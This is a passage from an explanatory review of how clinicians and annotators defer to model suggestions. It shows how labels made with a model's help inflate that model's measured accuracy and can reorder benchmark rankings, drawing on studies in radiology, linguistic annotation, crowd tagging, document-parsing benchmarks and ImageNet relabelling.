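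Of the 216 changes, 60.6% moved closer to the joint rating of two experts and 37.0% moved further away. For 36.6% of the changes, residents said the software had shown them something they had overlooked, and for 32.4% they said they had trusted it over their own judgment. The results show signs of both justified updating and automation bias, though Cîrlig and colleagues say they can't confirm the bias. Like the 7% in the pathology experiment, the 9.7% doesn't measure how often residents deferred to the software. No group reread the images without it, and seeing their earlier ratings may have anchored residents to their first answers.

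### What makes clinicians more or less likely to follow

Experience helped readers in the experiments that compared different levels of it, but did not fully protect them. Even the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment misread most of the cases where the suggestion was wrong. The Nottingham readers, who lost 32 points of sensitivity, worked in the National Health Service's breast-screening programme. The aneurysm study had more encouraging results for experts, but it included only three very experienced readers.

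Clinicians' initial confidence also matters. The residents in Cîrlig and colleagues' study rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and they later changed 27.0% of the ratings they had given with a confidence of 2 but only 3.6% of those with a confidence of 5. Among the aneurysm readers, however, most of the ratings that rose with the software had been confident negatives. Kim and colleagues had told the readers to look at the software's marks before the original images, which may have made their first impressions less independent.

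Explaining a model's predictions may do little to help clinicians spot its mistakes. The Hospitalist reports that Jabbour and colleagues randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. With the biased models, accuracy was 61.7% without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations may also add little when the advice is correct. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the regions that influenced the prediction raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

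Another proposal is to display the model's confidence so that users know when to be careful. These experiments did not test that properly. Early-stage residents in the fictional breast cases saw a precise percentage every time and were misled by it, but the percentage was the estimated risk of cancer and did not show how reliable that estimate was.

The effect of the error rate is also uncertain, because none of these experiments varied it. The deference rate counts only disagreements, so a high rate of planted errors does not automatically inflate it. Frequent errors may even lower it, if clinicians notice them and stop trusting the system. Suppose a simulated system is wrong on 30 cases in 100, and clinicians who would have been right alone follow it in 40% of them, producing 12 wrong labels. A real model might be wrong on 2 cases in 100, but clinicians who rarely see it fail might follow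 it both times. There would then be 2 wrong labels instead of 12, even though the deference rate would be 100% instead of 40%.

### Rejecting correct advice

Clinicians also reject correct suggestions. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls the tendency to reject an algorithm's information "algorithmic aversion". In the mammography experiment, radiologists at every level rejected a correct suggestion about one time in five. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, when an AI tool suggested the right diagnosis, clinicians reached it in 62.5% of cases and rejected it in more than a third. When the tool was wrong, their accuracy was 40.0%.

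In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either the usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4, a language model. The median scores were 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians would have scored much higher if they had adopted answers of that quality, but they may not have seen such answers, because poor prompts could have produced worse ones. Goh and colleagues also suggested that physicians dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impressions, but they did not test either explanation.

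Clinicians who distrust a model may wrongly reject some of its correct predictions. A developer who scores the model against their labels can then find it less accurate than it is. In the same department, some doctors may follow the model too readily while others ignore it, and an average rate of agreement can hide both errors.

### From the laboratory to the patient's record

Laboratory readings differ from clinical work, and the differences could change these results in either direction. Nobody is harmed if a reader gets a test case wrong, and readers may have more time than on a busy ward. The mix of cases is also unusual. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used equal numbers of women with and without cancer to examine how prevalence and AI support affect radiologists. In a large Swedish screening trial that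 Sánchez reviews, reading with AI support found cancer in 6.4 women per 1,000, compared with 5 per 1,000 for standard reading. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI support. A displayed prediction can therefore do more good than harm even if it misleads readers when it is wrong.

Evidence from practice is thinner and mixed. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of automated heart-tracing readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary drugs in 10%. The acceptance rate is well below the roughly 45% for missed cancers in the Nottingham study, but the tasks were too different for the comparison to be much evidence about laboratories in general.

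By contrast, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a 2026 randomised trial in which physicians' notes looked similar whether or not a chatbot had assisted the consultation. A classifier could barely distinguish the groups, and there were no significant differences in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence about individual diagnoses, because a comparison of groups can miss changes that affect only a few patients or cancel each other out.

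When a clinician confirms a diagnosis with the model's prediction on the screen, the recorded label reflects any deference to the model as well as her own opinion. The experiments suggest that the model will most influence clinicians who are junior or unsure. Unsure clinicians are likely to be looking at difficult cases, where a developer most needs to know whether the model is right. But rates of deference vary too much between tasks and readers for a developer to correct its labels using a rate from an experiment. It would need clinicians like those who confirm its labels to read a sample of its own cases without seeing the predictions.

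## Annotators who correct suggested labels

Many annotators now start from labels that a model has filled in, a method developers call **pre-annotation**. Producing labels is their whole job, whereas clinicians who confirm a model's output are usually treating a patient and produce the label as a by-product.

The developer first runs a model over unlabelled text or images and loads its output into the annotation software, so annotators see the suggested labels when they open each item. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting*, Belcavello, Matos and colleagues (2025) let annotators of Brazilian television news accept a suggestion, delete it, change it, or add a label that the model had missed, and recorded which option they used. If a dataset keeps only the final labels, its users can't tell which ones an annotator worked out and which ones an annotator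 left in place.

### Why accepting is easier than correcting

An annotator can accept a suggested label by reading it and moving on, but to correct it she has to notice the mistake, work out the right answer and enter it. Payment per item also gives her a financial reason to accept. If a developer pays 10 pence per item, and accepting takes 20 seconds while correcting takes a minute, an annotator who accepts everything earns £18 an hour and one who corrects everything earns £6.

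The software's defaults also matter, because a suggested label that is already selected becomes the final label unless the annotator changes it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports that on one subjective task, all five annotators agreed on 8% of items without help and 38% when GPT-4's labels appeared already highlighted. Some designs make annotators do more to accept a suggestion. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues had annotators copy each suggested video segment into their own workspace before they could use it. Suggestions still cut annotation time by 35% for most of the 18 volunteers.

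Hiding a model's suggestions can slow annotators down considerably. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) describes two annotators who checked a language model's emotion and sentiment labels on 40 pieces of text. When the researchers hid the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer. They went back to showing the labels for the next 160 texts.

### Early experiments on grammatical labels

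Linguists used pre-annotation decades before language models. According to a 1993 paper on the Penn Treebank, a large collection of English text with grammatical labels, tagging words by hand took twice as long as correcting a program's tags. Hand tagging also produced twice as much disagreement and about 50% more errors. Projects in German, French and Arabic then adopted the method.

Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, varied the quality of the suggestions by training eight taggers, programs that label each word as a noun, verb and so on, with accuracies from 66.5% to 96.4%. Two annotators needed about 7.5 and 11.5 minutes to tag ten sentences by hand, and about 2.5 minutes each to correct the best tagger's labels. Only the worst tagger made correction significantly slower. Fort and Sagot suggest that once errors are fairly rare, reading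 the sentences takes most of the time.

The effect on quality depended on the annotator. With the best tagger, the weaker annotator's accuracy rose from 94.1% to 97.1%, while the stronger annotator's barely changed. With a tagger that was right on 81.6% of words, the stronger annotator's accuracy fell from 98.1% to 95.8%, with mistakes so obvious that Fort and Sagot blamed lapses in concentration. This annotator made scattered mistakes when working by hand, but with the best tagger he or she repeated the tagger's recurring error of marking past participles as adjectives. Such errors are worse than scattered ones for measuring accuracy because the tagger's mistakes then match the labels. These comparisons used only 25 sentences each, and the annotators had already tagged the same sentences by hand.

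Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, ran a larger test on 360 sentences written by learners of English. Annotators marked each word's part of speech and its grammatical link to another word. For every sentence, one annotator worked from scratch and a second corrected the first one's labels. A third corrected the output of the Turbo parser, a program that assigns these links, and a fourth corrected that of another parser, RBG. None of the annotators making corrections knew whether the labels came from a person or a program.

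Berzak and colleagues then scored both parsers against all three sets of labels. The table gives the percentage of words where the parser's grammatical link matched the label.

| Labels used for scoring | Turbo parser | RBG parser |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotation, corrected | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Turbo output, corrected | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| RBG output, corrected | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The parsers scored equally well on the human labels, but each scored higher than the other on labels that annotators made by correcting its own output. Each also scored higher on the other parser's corrected output than on the human labels, probably because the two parsers shared some mistakes that annotators left uncorrected.

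These figures give a rough estimate of how often annotators deferred to the suggestions. Turbo's output differed from the human labels on 17.7% of words, but from the corrected version of that output on only 10.8%. If the annotators would otherwise have produced something like the human labels, they accepted Turbo's label in about 39% of the cases where they would have chosen a different one. The same calculation gives 32% for RBG, and about 49% for part-of-speech tags with either program. The annotators deferred this often despite months of experience. They had no reason to think that a machine had produced the suggestions, which suggests anchoring more than trust in automation.

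To check whether the annotators were right to accept the suggested labels, Berzak and colleagues asked a fifth annotator to rank the competing labels without knowing their source. The human label ranked higher in 57% to 64% of disagreements, depending on the parser and the type of label. This contradicts the Penn Treebank result, possibly because Berzak and colleagues had a second person check the hand-made labels. Correcting a program's output gives each sentence a second look, so comparing it with unchecked hand-made labels favours pre-annotation.

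When annotators had approved an answer that both parsers gave, the judges showed little preference for the human label. Berzak and colleagues therefore proposed that annotators review suggestions on which several parsers agree and label everything else from scratch. This would save time with little loss of quality, but the labels would still be biased towards the parsers' answers wherever the parsers made the same mistake.

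### Checking emission figures in company reports

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how effort, pay and first impressions affected 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and had to say whether the figure was correct. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions from a company's supply chain and the use of its products.) The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, and experts had already established the right answers.

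The experiment randomly varied three things. Half the workers had to type the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half the workers could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%. Beck and colleagues measured performance on the other seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were correct.

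The rate of undercorrection, meaning acceptance of a wrong suggestion, was 18% for errors such as swapped digits, about 23% for figures taken from the wrong year or type of emission, and 69% for errors that workers could recognise only by understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. These rates don't measure deference because, as in the mammography experiment, nobody did the task without suggestions. Workers also rejected some correct suggestions. In one table, only 21% of workers accepted the suggestion, which was right but required specialist knowledge to verify.

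Workers who had to type in the right figure made fewer corrections. They accepted more wrong suggestions but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues adjusted for workers' characteristics. Both changes still bring the labels closer to the model's suggestions, so the model could score higher even though the labels were no more accurate. Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the suggestions and another supply the corrections, so that rejecting a suggestion takes no more effort than accepting it.

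The bonus made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was small or because workers were already doing their best. The first three suggestions didn't change later behaviour either. Three may be too few to form an opinion, especially for someone who struggles to tell whether a suggestion is right. By contrast, Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff found in *Pre-annotation Matters* that annotators of an Alsatian dialect adapted their effort to how good the suggestions seemed.

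Workers' attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the workers answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions, though they also rejected more correct ones. This relationship held after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent.

Whether sceptics are better annotators than enthusiasts can depend on how accurate the model is. Suppose a sceptic accepts 30% of wrong suggestions and rejects 20% of correct ones, while an enthusiast accepts 40% and rejects 15%. With four wrong suggestions in seven, as in this experiment, the sceptic is right 74% of the time and the enthusiast 71%. If the model were right on 95% of items, the sceptic would be right on about 80% and the enthusiast on 84%. The sceptic would still catch more of the model's mistakes, which a developer needs to measure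 the model's accuracy.

### Experts who assign topics to documents

Experts may know enough to resist a bad suggestion, but their tasks often leave more room for interpretation. Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Effect*, gave four policy experts transcripts of interviews about AI policy in India. Two experts received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4 and produced a joint list of 12, mostly by merging or deleting topics. The other two worked without GPT-4's list and produced 27. All four then agreed on 20 topics, five of which were missing from GPT-4's list, including policing and surveillance.

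The experts next assigned these topics to the paragraphs of four new transcripts. Each did one transcript with GPT-4's suggestions and one without. Choi and colleagues measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two sets of labels match no more often than chance and 1 if they match perfectly. Agreement with GPT-4 averaged 0.44 when experts worked alone and 0.72 when they saw its suggestions. Their speed rose from 96 to 225 words a minute with suggestions, excluding one expert who was interrupted. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only four experts, but agreement was higher with suggestions on every transcript.

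Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tested whether a warning reduces annotators' bias towards suggested labels. In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, they had six analysts assign topics to school improvement plans from Missouri. Analysts agreed with the model 54.6% of the time when they worked alone and 73.4% when they saw its suggestions. When instructions also told them to be sceptical because the suggestions might anchor them, agreement was still 71.4%. The warning therefore did little to remove the bias, at least in this small group.

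Akter and colleagues also compared how often analysts assigned each of 13 topics and found no significant differences between the conditions. They concluded that analysts were not relying on the model significantly more than was warranted. But suggestions can change which paragraphs analysts assign a topic to without changing how often they assign it overall. The estimates were also so imprecise that the comparison could have missed a change of ten percentage points for some topics.

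### When several labels are defensible

If a task has a right answer, a suggestion can help an annotator find it. In *iSight* (2026), pathologists assessed stained tissue samples more accurately when they could revise their initial answers after seeing a model's prediction. Models can also find labels that annotators miss. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring facts about speakers from what they say, human annotators failed to label the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as the words of a vegetarian, but a language model then labelled it correctly.

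Some tasks have no single right answer. Belcavello and colleagues give the example of children who "started going to school", which an annotator could reasonably label as movement towards a building or as the start of an activity. Suppose that half of annotators would choose each label if they saw no suggestion. If a model suggests "movement", most may accept it, and the dataset will show a consensus that the annotators would not have reached on their own.

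Careful checking doesn't help in this case, because an annotator who examines the suggestion closely will find it defensible and leave it. Experiments with planted errors, like the mammography study, cannot detect this influence, because they measure only departures from a known right answer.

Suggestions don't always narrow the range of labels. Belcavello and colleagues found that annotators who corrected a model's output used a greater variety of labels than annotators who started from scratch. The model may have proposed readings those correcting the output would not have considered on their own. The added variety could make the dataset richer, but the offline condition would still fail.

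### Agreement between annotators who saw the same suggestion

Developers often check label quality by having two people label the same items and measuring how often they agree. The reasoning is that two people working separately are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. But if both have seen the same suggestion, they can agree because each accepted it.

Suppose two annotators label items as positive or negative, each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They will agree on 68% of items: 64% where both are right and 4% where both are wrong. Now suppose both see suggestions from a model that is also right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to theirs. Each copies the suggestion on a random 80% of items (a deference rate of 80%) and works alone on the rest. They now agree on 88% of items, which makes the labels look much more reliable, but each annotator is still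 right 80% of the time.

Agreement also rose in real studies. Between the school-plan analysts, it rose from a kappa of 0.57 without suggestions to 0.71 with them, and was 0.69 with the warning. In *iSight*, it rose from 0.63 to 0.70 after pathologists saw the predictions. Beck and colleagues caution that studies reporting high-quality labels from pre-annotation often measured quality by this kind of agreement.

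Higher agreement can also reflect better labels. In Fort and Sagot's experiment, agreement on a similar scale was 0.947 when annotators labeled by hand and 0.983 when they corrected the best tagger's output, which also made the weaker annotator more accurate. Agreement alone can't distinguish that improvement from annotators deferring to the same suggestions. Berzak and colleagues note that shared suggestions can also create disagreement, if one annotator follows a wrong suggestion and the other corrects it.

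To measure agreement without the influence of suggested labels, Berzak and colleagues had pairs of annotators label 300 Penn Treebank sentences independently, with a separate reviewer for each annotator. The pairs agreed on 95.7% of part-of-speech tags. Published taggers already matched more than 97% of the Treebank's own tags, a higher rate than the trained annotators' agreement with each other. The taggers may have learned conventions that the new annotators applied less consistently. But the Treebank's original annotators had also produced its tags by correcting a tagger's output, which could have made those tags easier for later taggers to match.

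## Accuracy estimates from test labels made with a model's help

A model scores higher on a test set that annotators made by correcting its output than on one they labeled without its help. The parsers in Berzak and colleagues' experiment gained about 6 and 7 points this way. The gain depends on how often the unassisted labels would have matched the predictions and on the deference rate.

### How deference raises the score

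Suppose a model labels 1,000 cases, and people working alone would agree with it on 700. Call this unassisted agreement A, here 0.70. If those people see the predictions and have a deference rate d of 0.5, they adopt the prediction in 150 of the 300 cases where they would have disagreed. The model now matches 850 labels, and its measured accuracy is 85%. In general:

measured agreement = A + d(1 − A)

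A developer can't calculate A from the 85% alone, because an A of 0.85 with no deference would give the same figure as an A of 0.50 with a deference rate of 70%.

Weak models gain the most, because people disagree with them more often and so have more chances to defer. With a deference rate of 50%, a model with an A of 0.50 scores 0.75 and a model with an A of 0.90 scores 0.95, so a gap of 40 points shrinks to 20. If several developers each score their own model on labels made with its help, the models will look closer in accuracy than they are.

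Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues arrived at almost the same formula from image-labelling data in *Label Smarter, Not Harder* (2023). They compared annotators who saw a proposed class with annotators who did not, and found that acceptance rose almost linearly with the share of people who would have chosen that class unprompted. Their equivalent of d is the chance that an annotator accepts a proposal she would not normally have considered (*Annotating Ambiguous Images*, 2023). It ranged from about 10% on small photographs of everyday objects to 58% on plankton images. Dividing the average rise in acceptance by the most it could have risen gives a narrower range, 18% to 44%, on the same four datasets.

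The formula assumes that people never reject a prediction they would have agreed with. Schmarje and colleagues allowed for such rejections by capping acceptance at 99%. In tasks where people often distrust the model, the first term shrinks and the model gains less.

In principle, a developer who knows d can use the formula to calculate the true accuracy from the measured one. If the measured accuracy is 85% and d is 0.5, the true accuracy is 70%. But if d were really 0.4, the true accuracy would be 75%, and if it were 0.6, about 63%. In practice, such corrections have removed only part of the bias, between 20% and 65% of it in Schmarje and colleagues' four datasets.

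Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) re-annotated four well-known image collections in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* and found that the effect of seeing a proposed label varied considerably. The proposed class for each object came from other annotators, not a model. Seeing it raised the share of annotators who chose that class by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects in one collection, but not at all for street scenes in another.

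### How deference changes a ranking

When annotators see a model's predictions, their labels raise that model's estimated accuracy more than other models', which can change how the models rank.

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 yes/no cases, models X and Y are each right on 800, and their errors are independent. People working alone would label every case correctly. The annotators, however, see X's predictions and defer to them half the time, so they copy 100 of X's 200 mistakes into the labels.

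| Group of cases | Cases | X matches the label | Y matches the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 640 | 640 | 640 |
| Only X right | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| Only Y right | 160 | 80 | 80 |
| Both models wrong | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 900 | 740 |

X scores 90% and Y scores 74%, although they are equally accurate. In the third row, annotators copied X's mistake on 80 cases, so Y loses credit for its 80 right answers. In the last row, they copied X's mistake on 20 cases where Y had made the same mistake, so Y gains credit for 20 wrong answers.

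A perfect model would also score 90% on these labels, because its correct answers would be marked wrong wherever annotators copied X's mistakes. If annotators copied more than half of X's mistakes, X would outscore a perfect model.

Y scores slightly lower on tasks with many possible labels, because two models that are both wrong often give different answers. If Y's wrong answers never matched X's, Y would get no credit in the last row and would score 72%.

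### Crowd workers who tagged conversations about Covid-19

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara measured both deference and its effect on scores. They took 200 quotes from group conversations about the pandemic and vaccination, held in New York in 2022. Five online workers read each quote and chose whichever of 20 tags applied, such as "Employers" if a workplace had influenced the speaker's health decisions. A tag normally counted if at least three of the five chose it.

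One group worked without suggestions. A second saw GPT-4's tags listed below the quote, a third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and a fourth saw the suggested tags already highlighted on the form. Three more groups repeated parts of the experiment with suggestions from the language model Llama 3.1 or with conversations from Boston.

The table shows what share of GPT-4's tags the workers also applied. The ranges cover the three formats.

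| Workers who had to choose the tag | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least three of five | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four of five | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

The 38% came from the pre-highlighted format. Saying that the tags came from AI made little difference.

If the three-vote majority is treated as a single confirmer, its deference rate was between 68% and 78%, much higher than the 32% to 49% among Berzak and colleagues' annotators. Voting may explain some of the difference. Developers use votes to cancel out individual mistakes, but a vote can also amplify an influence that pushes every voter the same way. Suppose each worker has a 40% chance of choosing a tag unaided and a 70% chance after seeing it suggested, which is a deference rate of 50%. The chance that at least three of five workers choose it then rises from 32% to 84%, which is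 a deference rate of 76% for the majority.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result. Workers who saw suggestions spent longer on each quote than workers who didn't, though they also had an extra question to answer. Both groups failed checks of basic understanding about equally often.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara then scored the models using F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's tags that match the labels) and recall (the share of the labels that the model found). If the workers apply a tag to 30 quotes, the model applies it to 40, and 20 quotes get it from both, precision is 20/40, recall is 20/30, and F1 is 2 × 20/(30 + 40), or 0.57. F1 is more informative than plain accuracy for rare tags, because a model that never used a tag found in 4 of 200 quotes would be 98% accurate on it but have an F1 of 0.

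GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 and Llama's was 0.44 against the unassisted labels. Each rose to 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen that model's suggestions as a list. GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76 for the tag on health education by community organisations, but stayed at 0.81 for the tag on the post-pandemic future.

The suggestions also changed what the quotes appeared to show about New Yorkers. Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19 quotes in which someone had based a health decision on data, while workers who didn't see them found 4.

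The preprint of *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* reports 410 annotators, while the abstract in the conference proceedings reports 350. Seven groups of 50 make 350, so the larger number may include replacements. The task is a more important limitation, because agreement among workers without the model's help was low to medium. People probably defer to a model less on tasks where they are surer of the answer.

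### Are the assisted labels better?

A developer could reply that GPT-4 may have been right. If the workers missed tags that applied and added them once GPT-4 suggested them, 0.79 is closer to the truth than 0.47.

Some of the gain of d(1 − A) comes from people correcting their own errors, and the rest comes from people copying the model's errors. Suppose people working alone are right on 850 of 1,000 yes/no cases and the model is right on 750. Both are right on 650, only the people on 200, only the model on 100, and neither on 50. They agree on 700 cases, so A is 0.70.

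If people defer on half of the disagreements regardless of who is right, they correct 50 of their own errors and copy 100 of the model's, so the labels fall from 85% correct to 80%. If they are more discerning, they might correct 80 and copy 70, which raises the labels to 86% correct. The model scores 85% against either set of labels because people adopted 150 of its predictions each time.

The model's true accuracy is 75%. Its measured accuracy is 70% against the unassisted labels, which is 5 points too low, and 85% against the discerning people's labels, which is 10 points too high. So assisted labels can be more accurate than unassisted ones and still give a worse estimate of the model's accuracy. Of the 140 mistakes left in the discerning people's labels, 120 match the model's own mistakes, which are then counted as correct. This makes the labels a bad choice for testing this model, though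 they might be a good choice for training another.

To find out how much of a gain comes from corrections, someone has to compare the assisted and unassisted labels where they differ, without knowing which is which. Berzak and colleagues did this, and their judge preferred the human label in most disagreements. For the New York conversations, the community workers who wrote the list of tags also labelled quotes themselves. Comparing both sets of crowd labels with theirs would be a useful test, at least if the aim is to apply the tags as the community understood them.

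Scores from other models are weaker evidence of whether the labels improved, because models often share errors, as Berzak and colleagues' two parsers probably did. Corrections should raise the score of an unrelated model, and copied errors should lower it, as they lowered Y's, but a model that makes the same errors can gain from the copied ones. GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other more than with the unassisted workers, and Llama's F1 against GPT-4's tags was 0.62. Llama would probably have scored higher on labels made with GPT-4's help, whether or not those labels were better.

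Agreement between a person and a model is ambiguous in the same way, since it can reflect a correct label or a bias they share. *JABER* (2026) proposes a quality control method that gives each explanation a probability and updates it as new judgments arrive. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) warns that audits that look for disagreements between a model and the labels underestimate severe bias once the model has learned the faulty labels, because the disagreements disappear. A sample that people label without seeing any predictions avoids these problems, provided the people don't already share the model's errors.

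### Test sets labelled with an earlier version's help

Suppose annotators correct the output of version 1 of a model, and the developer freezes the labels and uses them a year later to test version 2. The labels meet the offline condition for version 2, because nothing it outputs can change them. They can still favour it over a competitor, because version 2 may repeat mistakes of version 1 that the annotators missed.

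In the earlier example of 1,000 yes/no cases, version 1 is right on 800, and annotators copy half of its 200 mistakes. Version 2 is right on 850. It fixes 80 of version 1's mistakes, repeats the other 120, and makes 30 new ones. A competitor is also right on 850, but its mistakes are independent of version 1's, so it repeats only 30 of version 1's mistakes.

Annotators copied 100 of version 1's mistakes into the test labels. Version 2 gains credit for repeating 60 of them and loses credit for fixing the other 40, so it scores 87%. The competitor gains credit for repeating 15 and loses credit for getting 85 right, so it scores 78%. On a yes/no task, these labels raise a model's score if it repeats more than half of the copied mistakes.

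Version 1 scores 90% on the same test. A developer comparing the two versions would conclude that version 2 is 3 points worse, when it is really 5 points better, and might decide not to release it. Yet the same labels make version 2 look more accurate than a competitor that is equally accurate.

Results on KITTI, a collection of street scenes, show how much a model can gain by missing the same objects as a test set's labels. Penquitt and colleagues tested three object detectors trained on KITTI's original labels. The detectors scored between 65 and 79 out of 100 on those labels but only about 27 on new ones, which included many objects the first annotators had left out. Grounding DINO, a detector that can search for any object named in words, rose from 29 to 39 and from fourth place to first. Some of the change comes from regions deliberately ignored in KITTI rather than from mistakes, and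 no model had helped with the labels. But a detector that has learned to leave out the same objects as earlier annotators has an advantage similar to version 2's.

Rankings don't always change this much. On two of the other collections, Penquitt and colleagues found that re-annotation barely changed the order of the detectors. But when *RePOPE* (2025) corrected a benchmark that tests whether models can tell if an object is in a picture, some models near the top fell to the bottom. How much a ranking changes depends on whether some models share the label errors more than others.

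Errors can also outlast the original benchmark when developers copy its frozen labels, mistakes included, into new benchmarks (Land, 2026, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*). Land also reports a possible way to detect models that have learned such mistakes. On items his method identified as mislabelled, the output of one reward model (a model that rates other models' answers) matched the wrong label 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land suggests that the model had been exposed to the benchmark or that its developers had tuned it too closely to the test. A developer could run the same check on version 2, using labels that later turned out to be wrong.

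### Recent benchmarks with model-assisted labels

Several recent benchmarks report using test labels made with a model's help. Typing out thousands of pages by hand is slow, so the practice is common in document parsing, where a model turns the image of a page into text, tables and formulas.

*MDPBench* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark covering 17 languages. Three models, dots.ocr, PaddleOCR-VL and Qwen3-VL, transcribed each part of a page, and the software kept the version most similar to the other two. If all three differed too much, Gemini-3-pro provided the draft. Annotators then corrected the drafts, and a second person checked them. The selection rule relies on the models making different mistakes, so a mistake that two models share is more likely to reach the annotators in the draft.

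The five highest scores on the benchmark's digital pages belong to Gemini-3-pro, dots.ocr, PaddleOCR-VL and newer versions of the last two. We would expect this if the labels had inherited errors from the models' drafts, but also if Li and colleagues had chosen the best models to write those drafts.

One way to look for favouritism is to compare results with those from a benchmark whose labels nobody made by reading the page image. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) presents such a benchmark, PureDocBench. Language models wrote its pages as web code, and the labels come from that code. On Li and colleagues' digital pages, dots.ocr scored 14 points higher than Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model, but on PureDocBench's clean pages it scored 2 points lower. HunyuanOCR, which had no part in drafting Li and colleagues' labels, shifted similarly, from 5 points ahead of Qwen3.5-9B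 to 8 points behind, so most of dots.ocr's shift probably comes from differences between the two sets of documents.

In *ParseBench* (2026), models also helped to direct the checking. Gemini 3.0 Flash transcribed the pages, a second pass by a model flagged possible mistakes, and annotators used those flags to guide their review. They were less likely to notice a mistake that the second pass had missed. The successor, *ParseBench-2* (2026), used frontier models to refine the labels further, and its developers manually reviewed the pages on which each parser scored lowest. This should reveal a copied error if it greatly lowers other parsers' scores. One wrong digit in a large table could easily go unnoticed, because the page would still score well.

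Reviewers may also leave a model's style in place while correcting its facts. GPT-5.2 helped write the reference descriptions of flaws in satellite images for *SenseBench* (2026), and people then edited and filtered them. The paper lists model-specific writing patterns as a possible bias. If scoring depends partly on wording, a model related to GPT-5.2 could score higher without being any better at identifying the flaws.

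The largest of these efforts is a new set of labels for ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers have used to compare vision models since 2012. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. Their annotators saw predictions from two vision models as they worked. A later round of checking, still under way, instead uses predictions from multimodal language models, which process both images and text.

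The new labels raised the scores of multimodal language models by 5 to 6 points, and those of conventional models trained on ImageNet by at most 1.2. SigLIP2, which is the same general type of model as one whose predictions the annotators saw, overtook two conventional models. A good explanation is that the conventional models had learned ImageNet's old mistakes and lost that advantage when annotators corrected them, which could have happened without any deference to the predictions. The new test is also more lenient, because it accepts any valid label when a photograph shows several objects. Volkov and colleagues removed the models' names from the predictions, but acknowledge that the predictions may still have influenced annotators.

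Volkov and colleagues also cite an earlier test on difficult images where GPT-4o had disagreed with the annotators. When shown GPT-4o's answer, the annotators adopted it or added it to their own in about half of the cases. Volkov and colleagues count GPT-4o as right in those cases and the annotators as right in the rest. But annotators who deferred to the model half the time would have produced the same split even if GPT-4o had been wrong every time.

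## Clinical alerts that trigger the tests and treatments used as labels

For many hospital models, software computes the label later from the tests and treatments that clinicians ordered, instead of a person choosing it. An alert that prompts those orders therefore helps to produce the label. Most of the evidence concerns sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Hundreds of American hospitals run software that scores patients for their risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score is high.

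### How software finds sepsis in hospital records

No single test confirms sepsis, so researchers usually identify it with some version of Sepsis-3, a 2016 consensus definition that combines organ dysfunction with suspected infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) applied one version to 227,091 hospital encounters in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They recorded organ dysfunction when a patient's SOFA score, which grades how well organs such as the lungs and kidneys are working, changed by at least two points.

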